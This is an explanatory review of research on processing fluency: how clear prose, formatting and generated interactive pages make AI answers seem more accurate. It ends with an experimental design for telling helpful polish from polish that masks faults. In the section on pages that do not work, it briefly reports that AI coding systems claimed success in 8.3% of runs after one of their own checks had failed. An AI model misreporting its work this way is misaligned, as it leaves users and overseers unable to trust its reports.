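People may find a clearly worded answer about chest pain easier to believe than a clumsy one that gives the same advice, although the clear one is no more likely to be right. Psychologists attribute part of this effect to processing fluency, which is how easy information feels to take in.

### How ease turns into belief

Suppose the student reads "Apply by 14 March" in large, dark type. The short words and strong contrast make the sentence easy to read. The student feels this ease without thinking about what caused it. If someone then asks whether the date is right, the ease makes the student more inclined to say yes.

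Answers that read easily seem more accurate because people notice the feeling of ease more readily than its cause. Schwarz et al. (2021), reviewing several decades of research, list many things that produce much the same feeling, including clear print, a coherent argument and having met the information before. People have to guess what the feeling means, and their guess usually depends on the question they are answering. People asked whether they have seen a word before are more likely to say yes if it is clearly displayed, and when asked how long a word was on the screen, they tend to give a longer time if they have seen it before. Similarly, someone deciding whether a statement is true may take ease as a sign of truth.

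The classic evidence concerns repetition. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a 1977 experiment in which Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge forty statements. Some were true, such as that lithium is the lightest metal, and others were false, such as that the People's Republic of China dates from 1947. In a later session, people judged twenty of the same statements mixed with twenty new ones, and thought the repeated ones more likely to be true. But some people may have remembered a statement and taken the memory as confirmation, rather than relying on a feeling of ease.

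Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, avoided this problem by changing only the colour of the print. In their experiment, 229 students read 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some statements were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the easier ones more often.

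The colour of a sentence has nothing to do with whether its claim about geography is true, so colour clearly inflated the ratings. The effect was small, at about 0.13 of the typical spread in judgments. Repetition has a larger effect, which Dechêne and colleagues put at 0.49 in a 2010 analysis of 70 studies.

Wording can also affect how true a statement seems. Reber and Unkelbach cite an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people found sayings more believable when they rhymed. "Birds of a feather flock together" seemed truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly".

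### Long words and hard fonts

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) tested whether difficult writing makes its author seem less intelligent. Many writers expect the opposite. Of 110 Stanford students, 86.4% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

In the first of Oppenheimer's five experiments, 71 students each read an extract from an application to study English at graduate school and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original. Others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced either every third noun, verb and adjective or all of them with the longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), the original averaged 0.67, the version with a third of these words replaced averaged −0.17, and the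 version with all of them replaced averaged −2.1.

Swapping words mechanically may have made the essays worse, so Oppenheimer tried other methods. He compared two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, and he replaced long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. In the last two experiments, he kept the wording the same and changed the font or printed the text with low toner. The table shows students' ratings of the author's intelligence on a scale from 1 to 7.

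| What made the text harder to read | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| More complex translation, with Descartes named as author | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| More complex translation, with no author named | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Long words in a sociology abstract | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Hard-to-read italic font | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Faint, streaky print | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The faint print had the opposite effect from the rest. Oppenheimer argues that students could see the printer was to blame, tried to allow for it, and overcorrected. This is plausible, but the experiment had only 27 participants. It is also unclear why students didn't make the same allowance for the font, since those Oppenheimer interviewed knew the author hadn't chosen it. Schwarz et al. cite another study in which people who realised a font was hard to read were no longer influenced by it.

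Some of the other results are statistically weak. The difference between fonts is significant only on a one-sided test. Oppenheimer also reports that long words had a significant overall effect on admissions, but his test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The best evidence is that difficult wording lowered ratings across three very different kinds of text.

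The admissions experiment also allows a rough test of whether easy wording hides weaknesses, because the essays varied in quality. If it does, it should have helped the poor essays more than the good ones. Oppenheimer found no reliable difference. But he divided 71 readers among 18 versions, or about four readers each, so he could have missed any difference that wasn't very large.

### Feeling that one has understood

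Ease can also mislead people about how much they know. In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a lecture delivered either smoothly or haltingly. Students who saw the smooth lecture thought they had learned more, but they had not. Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found the same with online lectures, and also found that a smooth delivery affected how students rated the instructor.

A smooth lecture may sometimes teach more, as Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) report in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*. But students who feel they have learned more can't tell from the feeling alone whether they have. Similarly, a developer who asks users how well they understood an answer can't tell from their replies alone whether they understood it.

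Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, asked 128 people about charts that show how an AI system reached a decision. When the charts came with a written explanation from another AI model, people rated their understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust in the system 0.26 points higher. The researchers did not test whether people understood the charts better. People may well have understood more, since the explanations added information as well as making the charts easier to follow. Ratings rose most among people with the least experience of such charts, who had the most to learn but were probably also the least able to spot a mistake.

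### Pictures that failed to persuade

Research on brain images suggests that not every improvement in an answer's appearance makes it more convincing. In *Seeing is believing* (2008), McCabe and Castel reported that people rated the scientific reasoning in neuroscience articles higher when the articles came with a brain image than when they came with a bar graph or no image.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on this finding and failed. They then repeated the original study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their results with the original data, they found that a brain image had little or no effect.

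The same team replicated a related finding about the persuasive power of neuroscience, so people had not simply become wary of it, according to BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013). The digest suggests the article may already have contained persuasive neuroscience language, which left the image little to add.

This failure isn't direct evidence against processing fluency, since a brain image might persuade people by looking scientific rather than by making an article easier to read. But it does mean nobody should assume without testing that a chart or diagram makes an AI answer more believable.

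### When ease is a fair guide

Reber and Unkelbach argue that ease of processing is a reliable cue to truth if most of the statements a person meets are true. Suppose 70 of every 100 claims that someone hears about gardening are true. All 100 will feel easier to process when they come up again, and a person who believes them for that reason will be right 70% of the time. On a forum where only 30 in 100 claims are true, the same habit would be right 30% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Ease that comes from the colour of the print is no guide to truth, because false statements can be printed in a readable colour just as true ones can.

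Clear wording is probably a better cue to accuracy than colour because it often reflects clear thinking. Someone who understands tenancy law can usually explain a notice period in a sentence, while someone who doesn't may resort to vague language. Clear wording also makes an answer easier to check. A tenant can compare "two months' notice" with the law, but "appropriate notice" gives no length of time to compare.

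Clear writing makes errors easier to find, but it may also make readers less inclined to look for them. Schwarz et al. explain that difficulty can act as a warning that something is wrong, which leads people to examine the details.

People can learn to distrust statements that are easy to read. In experiments that Unkelbach reported in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, some people were trained on statements where the easily read ones were false and the others true. Afterwards, they were more inclined to believe statements that were hard to read. People who learned this from differences in print contrast also applied it to statements that were easier to process because they had been repeated. Schwarz et al. are less optimistic, because other research suggests that such lessons don't extend beyond the experiment or the kind of ease involved.

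Users of AI assistants would find this lesson harder to learn, because an assistant's wrong answers can read as smoothly as its right ones. The people in Unkelbach's training phase knew which statements were false, but someone who never checks an assistant's answers may go on trusting clear prose for years.

### From attractive screens to fluent answers

Elangovan and colleagues applied this research and the aesthetic-usability effect to the evaluation of language models. They argue that "what is beautiful is useful" extends to language, so people may mistake a fluent answer for a useful or truthful one. They therefore object to medical papers that use agreement scales to judge the accuracy of AI answers.

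They also warn that people may prefer a system that serves them worse. In one experiment they cite, participants preferred a two-level menu even though they were much faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. Researchers who evaluate language models seem to have paid little attention to this kind of research. Elangovan and colleagues searched 20 years of the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, for papers with "human" and "eval" in the title. Only 16 of those papers, fewer than 7%, mentioned user experience in the title or abstract.

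The position paper overstates the case for extending the aesthetic-usability effect to AI answers. It calls the strong influence of aesthetics on users well known and cites Tuch and colleagues, but that study found that an online shop's beauty had no effect on how usable people thought it was. Sonderegger and Sauer's phone experiment, which the paper also cites, supports the claim better. Because it is a position paper, it doesn't test whether fluent AI answers seem truer than clumsy ones. It found that 9 of 19 medical papers used agreement scales, which shows that a questionable method is common, but not that it led those papers to wrong conclusions.

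### When the source is on the screen

Four experiments from 2026 come closer to testing how people judge AI answers. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice when a readable translation leaves things out. They told 306 people that a system called TransLingo had translated two English texts into Chinese and back again, but the researchers had prepared all the translations in advance.

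Some participants read simple stories, with sentences averaging 15 words. Others read passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words. Each text had a readable translation, which ChatGPT had paraphrased to be easy to follow, and a more faithful one, in which a researcher had restored missing content. Participants saw the original and the translation side by side and rated the translation's quality compared with the original, from 1 to 7.

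| Text | Readable version | Faithful version |
|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 5.27 | 5.85 |
| Marcus Aurelius | 5.21 | 5.23 |

With the simple stories, people clearly preferred the faithful version. With Marcus Aurelius, they rated the two versions almost equally, although the readable one had lost a great deal. On a scale where 1 means that two texts use the same content words, the readable version scored 0.14 against the original and the faithful version scored 0.45. Ratings of trust in the system followed a similar pattern. Seeing the original evidently wasn't enough to make people prefer the faithful version when the original was hard to understand.

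The easy version may not have fooled anyone. People may have valued readability more because the original was so difficult, and a reader who can't get through a 72-word sentence does benefit from a simpler one. A single score for overall quality can't show whether people were fooled or just valued readability more. Even with Marcus Aurelius, the readable version didn't score higher than the alternative, but its missing content no longer lowered its score.

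The comparison itself also has problems. The researchers collected ratings of the readable and faithful versions in different periods between August 2023 and February 2025, so they did not assign people to the versions at random. They used only two texts at each level, and the texts differed in genre, style and length as well as difficulty. Participants could also compare English with English, which most people who need a translation can't do.

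### Trusting the answer with less behind it

In another experiment, reported in *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied retrieval-based answers, which an AI system writes after looking up relevant documents. They gave 21 online workers pairs of answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. The workers first chose without seeing any sources. One answer in each pair drew on relevant passages that covered the question well. The other used passages that covered only one aspect of it, or relied on what the model had learned in training.

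People trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons, though some of the other 216 were ties. In many comments, participants who favoured the worse answer said it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on, and one praised an answer for giving "practical, named resources". Specific examples made answers seem trustworthy whether or not the examples were factual. When the researchers added truthful notes about where the answers came from or what they left out, people trusted the better answer more in 165 of the 300 comparisons.

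The figure of 84 comes from a small group of workers. Six of them completed all five sets of questions and made 180 of the 300 comparisons. The researchers also defined quality by how they had produced each answer, but an answer written from a model's training may be correct, in which case trusting it is not a mistake. They did not vary clarity separately, so the evidence that clarity influenced people comes from the comments, and people don't always know why they prefer something.

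### More confident, but not always more accurate

In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) did compare people's judgments with the right answers. Their 98 participants decided whether each of 40 claims was true and said how sure they were. They could then ask for advice and change their minds. The advice came in eight styles, including stating the key fact directly, reasoning step by step, asking probing questions and surrounding the relevant fact with distracting detail.

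Advice raised overall accuracy from 56% to 72%, so people had some reason to feel more confident. But confidence rose with all eight styles of advice, while accuracy improved significantly with only five and did not improve at all with probing questions.

People liked the style with distracting detail best, although it was one of three that did not significantly improve accuracy. One participant said it provided facts and context in a "quick and uncomplicated format". Participants learned after every claim whether they were right, so they had a chance to see how much each style helped, but their preferences didn't match the results. Advice containing deliberate absurdities, such as a baseball player's career in underwater ping-pong, clearly improved accuracy but did not rank highly.

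These differences between styles are uncertain because each style came with its own five claims, and some claims may have been easier to correct than others. Accuracy with the favourite style did rise by about 10 percentage points, which may have been a real gain that the study was too small to confirm. The researchers also wrote most of the advice themselves, so the results show how people respond to styles an assistant could use, not to an actual assistant's answers.

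### Technical language and trained ears

In *Diptych* (Zhong, Roy and colleagues, 2026), the polished language was in the users' own judgments. Twelve musicians listened to pairs of recordings and wrote down the differences they heard. They then revised these judgments using a system that showed measurements of the recordings and an AI model's interpretation. Four expert listeners checked the original and revised judgments by ear, without knowing which were which.

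The later judgments were often longer and more technical, with references to beats per minute, stereo width and compression, but they were no better supported. Of 38 judgments that the researchers could match, two experts fully supported 24 before the musicians used the system and 23 afterwards. The musicians became more confident in 15 of the 35 judgments with complete confidence ratings, and about half of those 15 lacked full support from both experts.

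The system helped musicians notice things they had missed. They added ten new judgments, and both experts at least partly supported nine of them. At least part of this benefit came from presentation, because the system laid the recordings out so that people could find and compare passages, but it also supplied new information. The system also made mistakes, such as describing a singing voice in an instrumental track. The participant who rated its usability highest reported this mistake but still reported high trust in the results.

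Zhong and colleagues worry that technical wording hides the weakness of a judgment by making it sound more rigorous. Their experts' ratings suggest a limit to this danger. The experts, who could listen to the recordings, did not support the later judgments any more than the earlier ones, even though the later ones used more technical language. Someone who read the judgments without hearing the music might have been more impressed, but the study did not test this.

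### When readers can't check the content

These results suggest that presentation influences readers more when they can't check what an answer says. Technical language did not sway the experts who had the recordings, and readers of the simple stories noticed what the easier translation had lost. People choosing between two answers without sources had little to judge by except what they already knew and how the answers read.

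Readers may not check an answer even when they have the source. According to Schwarz et al., people rely more on information and less on feelings when they have the ability, motivation and time to think. Readers of Marcus Aurelius had the source but may have lacked the ability to use it. A student with the funder's website open in another tab can easily check the closing date but may not bother.

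The evidence for this condition is still indirect. None of the four experiments varied only how easily people could check an answer. Most of the research that Schwarz et al. cite on this point is about ease of remembering, not reading. In a typical experiment, people who struggled to recall many examples of their own assertive behaviour judged themselves less assertive than people who easily recalled a few. Ease can also affect people who think carefully, by making them more confident in their conclusions.

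A quick vote between two AI answers meets most of the conditions under which ease of reading should affect judgment. The voter may know little about the subject and has little to lose by being wrong. Schwarz et al. also say that ease has more influence when people can compare something easy with something harder, as voters can when two answers appear side by side.

But nearly all current assistants write fluently, so two answers may be about equally easy to read. Ease of reading would then have little effect on which one wins. It could still make both seem more accurate than they are and lead a voter to pick one when they should press "both are bad".

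## AI answers delivered as designed pages

Two chat answers from current assistants may read about equally well, but a designed page is easy to tell from a chat answer. An assistant with a generative interface builds a custom interactive page instead of writing chat text. Someone who asks about fractals might get sliders that grow a snowflake curve step by step, and the student applying for a grant might get a checklist with boxes to tick.

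These pages are the closest AI counterpart to the cash machines, phones and websites in the earlier experiments. People can do tasks with them, so researchers can compare how good a page seems with how well it works. However, presenting an answer as a generated page usually changes what the answer does as well as how it looks.

### From request to page

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Stanford and Georgia Tech that builds pages in stages. An AI model first turns the user's request into a specification of the user's goal and the features the page needs. It then plans which screens the user can move between and lists the possible states of each part of the page, along with the events that change them. A box on the grant checklist would have two states, ticked and unticked, and a click would switch between them. Next, the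 model writes the code, using ready-made parts such as maps and calculators, as well as material from a web search. The user's browser turns the code into a page.

The system revises the page before the user sees it. A model writes a scoring guide for each request, scores several versions out of 100, and builds the next round from the best one. The process stops when a version scores 90 or after five rounds, and it can take several minutes. For a question about quantum physics, the guide included visual structure and clarity, so the system selects partly for good presentation.

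*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that gives a single model a long set of instructions and tools for searching the web and making images. Small programs then repair common coding errors. An early version of the instructions told the model to avoid long stretches of text and to build something interactive even for simple questions, such as a working clock when a user asked for the time.

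### What raters preferred in Google's study

To test the system, the Google researchers drew 100 random requests that people had sent to Arena and dropped eight that seemed nonsensical or sensitive. Two raters judged each comparison. They preferred the generated page to ordinary formatted text in 82.8% of cases and the formatted text in 13.9%. They preferred the page to plain text in 97% of cases.

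Raters still preferred pages made by freelance web developers, choosing them in 50.0% of cases and the generated pages in 35.3%, with no preference in the rest. The researchers hired the developers, who spent three to five hours on each page and could use AI tools.

Other comparisons in the study suggest what the raters were responding to. They preferred formatted text to plain text in 81.1% of cases, although neither offers anything to click. If the wording was much the same, headings, bold type and lists must account for most of those votes. The top Google search result for a request is also a designed page, but it only narrowly beat formatted text, by 52.2% to 44.4%, and the generated page beat it by 90% to 6.7%. Raters evidently also valued a page built for the particular request.

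The comparison also left out generation time. Google's system often takes a minute or two to make a page, but raters saw only finished pages. This omission matters most for short questions. A second set of requests, which the researchers chose themselves, included "is 897 prime?", and few people would wait a minute for a page that answered it. Across that set, the generated page beat formatted text by 90.5% to 6.5%.

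The study also did not measure whether the pages were accurate; raters gave only an overall preference. The pages may have been more accurate than the ordinary answers, since the instructions in the paper's appendix require the model to support every factual claim with search results. The paper reports that "output errors" fell from 29% with an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to zero with Gemini 3, but these appear to be technical failures such as broken code. Raters could have preferred an attractive page that gave the wrong closing date for a grant, and the page could still have counted as free of errors.

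### Looks and efficiency in the Stanford study

Chen and colleagues asked for more detailed judgments. They recruited 428 online raters, all regular chatbot users with degrees, to compare answers to 100 AI-written requests. Three raters compared each pair of answers, and the majority decided the result.

The raters chose the better answer on seven qualities:

- how well it fitted the request
- how efficiently a user could reach their goal
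- usability
- how easy it was to learn to use
- clarity of information
- looks
- satisfaction with the interaction

They also gave an overall preference. Nobody asked them whether the information was true.

The table shows the percentage of requests on which the generated page won, then the percentage on which the alternative won. In the last row, the alternative is a page that Claude 3.7 made when simply asked to help "with UI", without the planning and revision.

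| Generated page compared with | Looks | Task efficiency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from Claude 3.7 | 89–3 | 81–14 | 84–12 |
| Text from GPT-4o | 80–13 | 54–41 | 69–30 |
| Simpler page from Claude 3.7 | 75–20 | 70–17 | 75–17 |

The comparison with Claude's text is not quite fair. In 26% of its answers, Claude had put some of the content in a separate document or small program. The researchers kept only the chat text, so some of those answers may have lost their most useful part. The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't have this problem.

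### For and against a halo

Raters could evidently find an answer much more attractive without finding it much more efficient. The page led GPT-4o's text by 67 points on looks but only 13 on task efficiency, while it led the simpler page by 55 points on looks and 53 on efficiency. If looks had simply coloured every other judgment, the larger lead on looks should have come with the larger lead on efficiency. The results are therefore evidence against a halo effect strong enough to override other judgments.

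A weaker halo effect is still possible. An ugly version of the same page might have lost to GPT-4o on efficiency, but the study didn't include one. The "task efficiency" ratings were also only impressions formed by trying out the answers. The researchers did not time the raters or check whether they had achieved anything.

Raters' comments give some support to a halo effect, or to the idea that raters inferred quality from appearance. Only 3.3% of the comments concerned credibility or professionalism, but 86.5% of those favoured the generated page. For a request about how to do market research, one rater called the page "more professionally written" and another thought its advice sounder. Chen and colleagues attribute this to layout and polish, since many raters said that both answers dealt with the request reasonably well. However, the page's advice may actually have been better, because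 the system had searched the web for material. Chen and colleagues also warn that a polished page may make users overconfident in content that could be false.

The page's advantage was much smaller when people supplied their own requests. Seventy-six participants each gave five questions of the kind they usually ask an assistant, and they preferred the page for 50.8% and the text for 41.1%. That difference, about 193 wins to 156, would be barely significant even if each person's five choices were independent, which they probably aren't. People may judge an answer more strictly when they actually want it. An interactive page may also have been less useful for their questions than for the original 100, half of which were chosen to suit one.

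Text answers and generated pages have both improved since GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, but better models don't necessarily make beautiful pages. *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) judged generated web pages by a standard that professional designers helped set, and even the leading models reached only moderate aesthetic quality. Ordinary raters may still find such a page far more attractive than a block of text.

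People may value practicality over beauty when they compare designs. *Usable but Conventional* (2026) compared early interface designs made by AI and by people, and found that practical qualities, such as clarity and ease of use, mattered most to users' ratings.

### What people got done

*When Interfaces Speak* (October 2026) used newer models and tested everyday tasks, such as changing a flight booking. A chat assistant might ask about the date, then the cabin class, then the choice of flight, while a generated interface can show the available flights and all the remaining choices on one screen. For each of 100 tasks, an AI model turned the interface into a text message with the same options and details. Three reviewers then did the task with the interface, and three others did it through text.

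Reviewers needed an average of 1.2 rounds of interaction with the interface, compared with 3.4 with text. An interaction ended only when the assistant had made the correct change to the booking, so the interface helped reviewers complete the task in fewer rounds and didn't just make a better impression.

The benefit may be smaller than it appears. A form with five fields counts as one round however long it takes to fill in, and the comparison did not report the total time people spent. It also had only six reviewers. The benefit probably came from having the right controls in one place, and a plain grey form might have worked just as well.

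The researchers also chose only tasks for which the interfaces had worked in every earlier test. This made the comparison of text and interface cleaner, but it excluded the main risk of using generated code, which is that it may not work. A separate test with simulated users included the failures. Averaged across nine AI models, the task completion rate was 4.5 percentage points higher for the system with generated interfaces than for one of the text-based systems, counting a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. The systems differed in other ways, so the interface may not explain the whole gain.

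Other studies suggest that good controls save time more reliably than they prevent mistakes. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested an assistant that gives help inside the program a person is already using. People finished tasks faster than with a separate chat assistant, averaging 192 seconds instead of 260 in one program. Accuracy was 100% compared with 91.7%, but that difference was not significant. *Software as Content* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which generated controls reduced mental effort and time, but could make people less effective when the controls offered too few options, a limit that typed replies don't have.

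The best evidence on learning comes from Google's Learn Your Way, an experimental system that turns a textbook chapter into illustrated text, slides, a narrated video, an audio lesson and a mind map. *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues, 2025) tested the system with 60 American students aged 15 to 18, who studied a chapter on the adolescent brain either in Learn Your Way or as an ordinary PDF. Students who used Learn Your Way scored 9.2 out of 12 on a test straight afterwards, against 8.2 for the others. Three days later they scored 4.7 out of 6 on a shorter test, against 4.0. The graders marked the written answers without knowing which version a student had used.

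Google's companion paper, *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), reports that both differences were significant (p = 0.03). Unlike in the preference studies, education experts also compared the new material with the original chapter, and they gave every format an average accuracy score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

However, the higher scores may not be due to presentation. Learn Your Way also gave students quizzes and feedback on their answers, and practice questions could have raised their scores even in a plain layout. The companion paper does not establish which part of the system helped most. The result is encouraging for the product as a whole, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to pay for better illustrations or better quizzes.

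A generated interface can also take more of people's time without a measurable benefit. *Vibe Interventions* (November 2026) compared generated apps for changing people's behaviour with a fixed app that used the same techniques. The generated apps did no better on any outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. The version that people could personalise and revise took a median of 32.4 minutes, while the fixed app took 8.4. The study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The fixed app was also already a competent design, which makes it a more demanding comparison than a wall of text.

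### Pages that look finished but don't work

An AI model can produce a convincing screen without the code that makes it work. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI coding systems the designs for 18 web and phone applications, then ran a program that tried to find and use each button, menu and text box. On the web applications, the systems averaged 0.64 out of 1 for putting controls in the right place and 0.54 for making them work. Thirteen of the 14 did worse on the second measure. GPT-6 Astra scored highest for placing controls, at 0.76, but scored 0.51 for making them work.

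Guo and colleagues also found at least one unresponsive control in 90.1% of the web applications they audited. The designs had an average of about 325 controls each, so one dead button may not matter, and the average scores are more informative. Even those scores may overstate the problem for AI answers, because a full application with a database is much harder to build than a page that answers one question. More worryingly, in 8.3% of runs the AI system reported success after one of its own checks had failed.

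*I-WebGenBench* (2026) found a similar gap in generated scientific web applications. When the applications' controls did nothing, the cause was usually missing code for responding to the user, rather than a display fault.

A dead button is easier to catch than a false date, because users discover it as soon as they press it. But someone choosing between two pages at a glance may never press it. Even people who do may not rate the page lower, since the students whose cash machines had unresponsive buttons rated them about as easy to use as the other students rated theirs.

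A control that works but sends the wrong information is harder to spot. *When Interfaces Speak* describes a flight-booking page that submitted "Economy" when the user wanted "Premium Economy" and gave no way to change it. Another page let the user pick only one hotel when the task called for two. In the study's error analysis, 800 of 1,200 simulated sessions failed. In 52% of the failures, the simulated user never completed a valid interaction with the page, and in most of the others the final booking details didn't match the correct ones. Some of these failures weren't the page's fault, because the simulated users also made mistakes and the scoring rejected some harmless differences.

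*Vibe Visualizing* (2026) comes closer to showing that good presentation can hide faults. Beginners used ChatGPT to make charts, and eight of them said they trusted it partly because the charts looked clear, even when the charts had design flaws they hadn't recognised. One called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although that person's charts had an average of 2.4 flaws. Participants rarely checked the results. But the study didn't test plainer charts with the same flaws, so beginners might have missed the flaws however the charts looked.

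Users are even less likely to notice security flaws, because an application that leaks passwords can work perfectly for the person using it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined applications that people had built mainly by describing what they wanted to an AI model. Of the publicly available ones, 91% had at least one vulnerability, and about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities were of critical or high severity. These results show that a working application can be unsafe in ways its users have no reason to suspect. They don't show that AI writes less secure code than people do, since software written by people has vulnerabilities too.

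Asking an AI coding assistant for secure code seems to help. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had an assistant build six web applications twice, using the same request except that one version included a section on security. The applications built with that section had 24 confirmed flaws in total, and the others had 51. Only manual testing uncovered the most serious flaw. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the study covered only six applications and built each version once.

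AI judges can miss faults too, which matters because developers use their scores to train models that build interfaces. The judge in *When Interfaces Speak* gave high scores to some interfaces whose controls couldn't submit what the user had chosen. It saw only the code and a text outline of the page, so attractive colours can't have misled it. It apparently assumed that the controls worked because the set looked complete. Another model, Claude Opus 5, compared the judge's scores with whether simulated users had completed their tasks, and revised the scoring rules to correct recurring mismatches. A small model trained with the revised rules completed 36% of tasks on average, up from 28% before that stage of training.

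## How to tell useful polish from polish that hides faults

Developers who train a model on ratings from people or an AI judge need to know whether good presentation raised those ratings by helping users or by hiding faults. They can test this by varying presentation and faults separately, and recording both how users rate the answers and what they achieve with them.

### Four versions of one answer

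Researchers could take a question such as how to apply for the travel grant and write a sound answer and a faulty one, each in a plain and a polished form. Each participant would get one of the four versions at random, use it to prepare an application, and then rate the answer. The cash machine experiment in 2000 used an early version of this design.

For each version, the researchers would record the average rating, R, and the users' result, Y, such as the percentage of people who send a complete application before the real closing date. Whoever scores the applications should know the correct requirements but not which version each person used.

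The presentation benefit is the effect of polish on Y. The amount of masking, M, is:

M = [R(plain, sound) − R(plain, faulty)] − [R(polished, sound) − R(polished, faulty)]

M is zero if polish doesn't change how much the fault lowers ratings. It is positive if polish masks the fault, so that the fault lowers the polished answer's ratings less than the unpolished one's, and negative if the fault lowers the polished answer's ratings more. The figures below are invented for illustration.

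| Version | Rating out of 10 (R) | Users who succeed (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, sound | 6.0 | 70% |
| Plain, faulty | 4.0 | 40% |
| Polished, sound | 7.0 | 80% |
| Polished, faulty | 6.5 | 42% |

When the content is sound, polish raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, so the polished answer deserves at least part of its higher rating. But the fault lowers the plain answer's rating by 2.0 points and the polished answer's by only 0.5, so M, the difference between the two drops, is 1.5. The polished faulty answer also has a higher rating than the plain sound one, although far fewer of its users succeed.

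Measuring Y also helps show whether raters are making a mistake. On the health website in the 2009 experiment, the attractive design seemed to make poor usability less harmful, so a smaller drop in ratings would have been partly fair. In the invented example, the fault does more harm when the answer is polished, lowering the success rate by 38 points instead of 30, so the smaller drop in the rating is not justified.

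Researchers need four times as many participants to measure the masking effect M as precisely as the average effect of polish. If each group has n people and ratings have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of M is 2s/√n, twice that of the average effect. With a standard deviation of 2 points and 20 people per group, about as many as in the cash machine experiment, the 95% margin of error for M is about 1.8 points, so a study could easily miss a masking effect of 1.5. With 80 people per group, the margin falls to 0.9.

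The rating scale can also make polish seem to hide faults when it doesn't. If most people would rate both polished answers above 10 on a longer scale, the scores will bunch at the top and hide the difference between the answers. Researchers can reduce this problem by using a scale with room at the top. They should also ask about accuracy and ease of use separately.

Researchers need to test a range of questions and faults, because a checklist might hide a wrong date but make a missing document obvious. If they plant the faults themselves, they know which answers are wrong without relying on raters. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji used deliberately flawed answers to study how crowd workers, experts and AI models compare them.

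### When presentation is part of the answer

The experiment works only if researchers can change an answer's presentation without changing its content, which isn't always possible. Applicants learn what to do first when the steps of an application are in order. Readers can use a heading such as "If you live abroad" to see whether the next paragraph applies to them. A longer answer may include a useful warning. If only the polished version has these features, its users may do better because they received more information. The translation study had a similar problem because its more readable versions had also lost content.

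The safest way to test the effect of presentation is to keep every word in the same order and change only the typeface, spacing and colour. But this leaves out much of what people mean by a well-presented answer. To test bigger changes, researchers could ask a separate group to list every fact and instruction in each version, then revise the versions until the lists match.

Comparing a polished answer with a plain version can't isolate the effect of looks when the order of the content carries meaning. Shuffling the steps in a set of instructions, for example, makes the instructions themselves worse. Researchers can still compare the two versions, but they should describe the result as the effect of a redesign rather than of its looks.

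The same formatting can also be useful in one answer and decorative in another. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare anonymous AI answers. It measured how formatting was related to an answer's odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). When people asked for code, answers with more code blocks (boxes that set code apart from other text) had 13% higher odds for each standard deviation of difference in number. When people asked for help with writing, answers with more code blocks had 6% lower odds. This makes sense, because a code block helps a programmer copy a program but has little use in a letter. However, the researchers sorted the requests with keyword rules they had not validated, so these results are only suggestive.

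### Adjusting rankings for style

Ranking websites can't prepare four versions of every answer, so some of them use statistics to remove the influence of style from votes they already have. They add a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = logistic(a − b + g(sA − sB))

The logistic function turns the number in brackets into a probability. The two models' strengths are a and b, and sA and sB measure the style of their answers, such as the number of headings. The number g measures how strongly style is associated with winning. The website estimates the strengths and g from all the votes at once, then ranks the models by strength alone.

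If g is 0.4 and two equally strong models differ by one unit of style, the model with more style should win about 60% of the votes. The adjustment attributes its extra wins to style, so they don't raise its rank.

The value of g is the same whether style helps people or misleads them. Suppose that on two websites, answers with headings win 60% of votes against otherwise equal answers without them. On the first, the headings help readers find what they need. On the second, they only make wrong answers look more reliable. Both websites get a g of 0.4 and make the same correction, which removes a bias on the second website but on the first removes credit for formatting that helped readers.

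The invented ratings show a further problem. Polish raised the sound answer's rating by 1.0 and the faulty answer's by 2.5, an average of 1.75. Subtracting that average from both polished answers gives these results:

| Version | Original rating | Adjusted rating | Users who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, sound | 6.0 | 6.0 | 70% |
| Polished, sound | 7.0 | 5.25 | 80% |
| Polished, faulty | 6.5 | 4.75 | 42% |
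| Plain, faulty | 4.0 | 4.0 | 40% |

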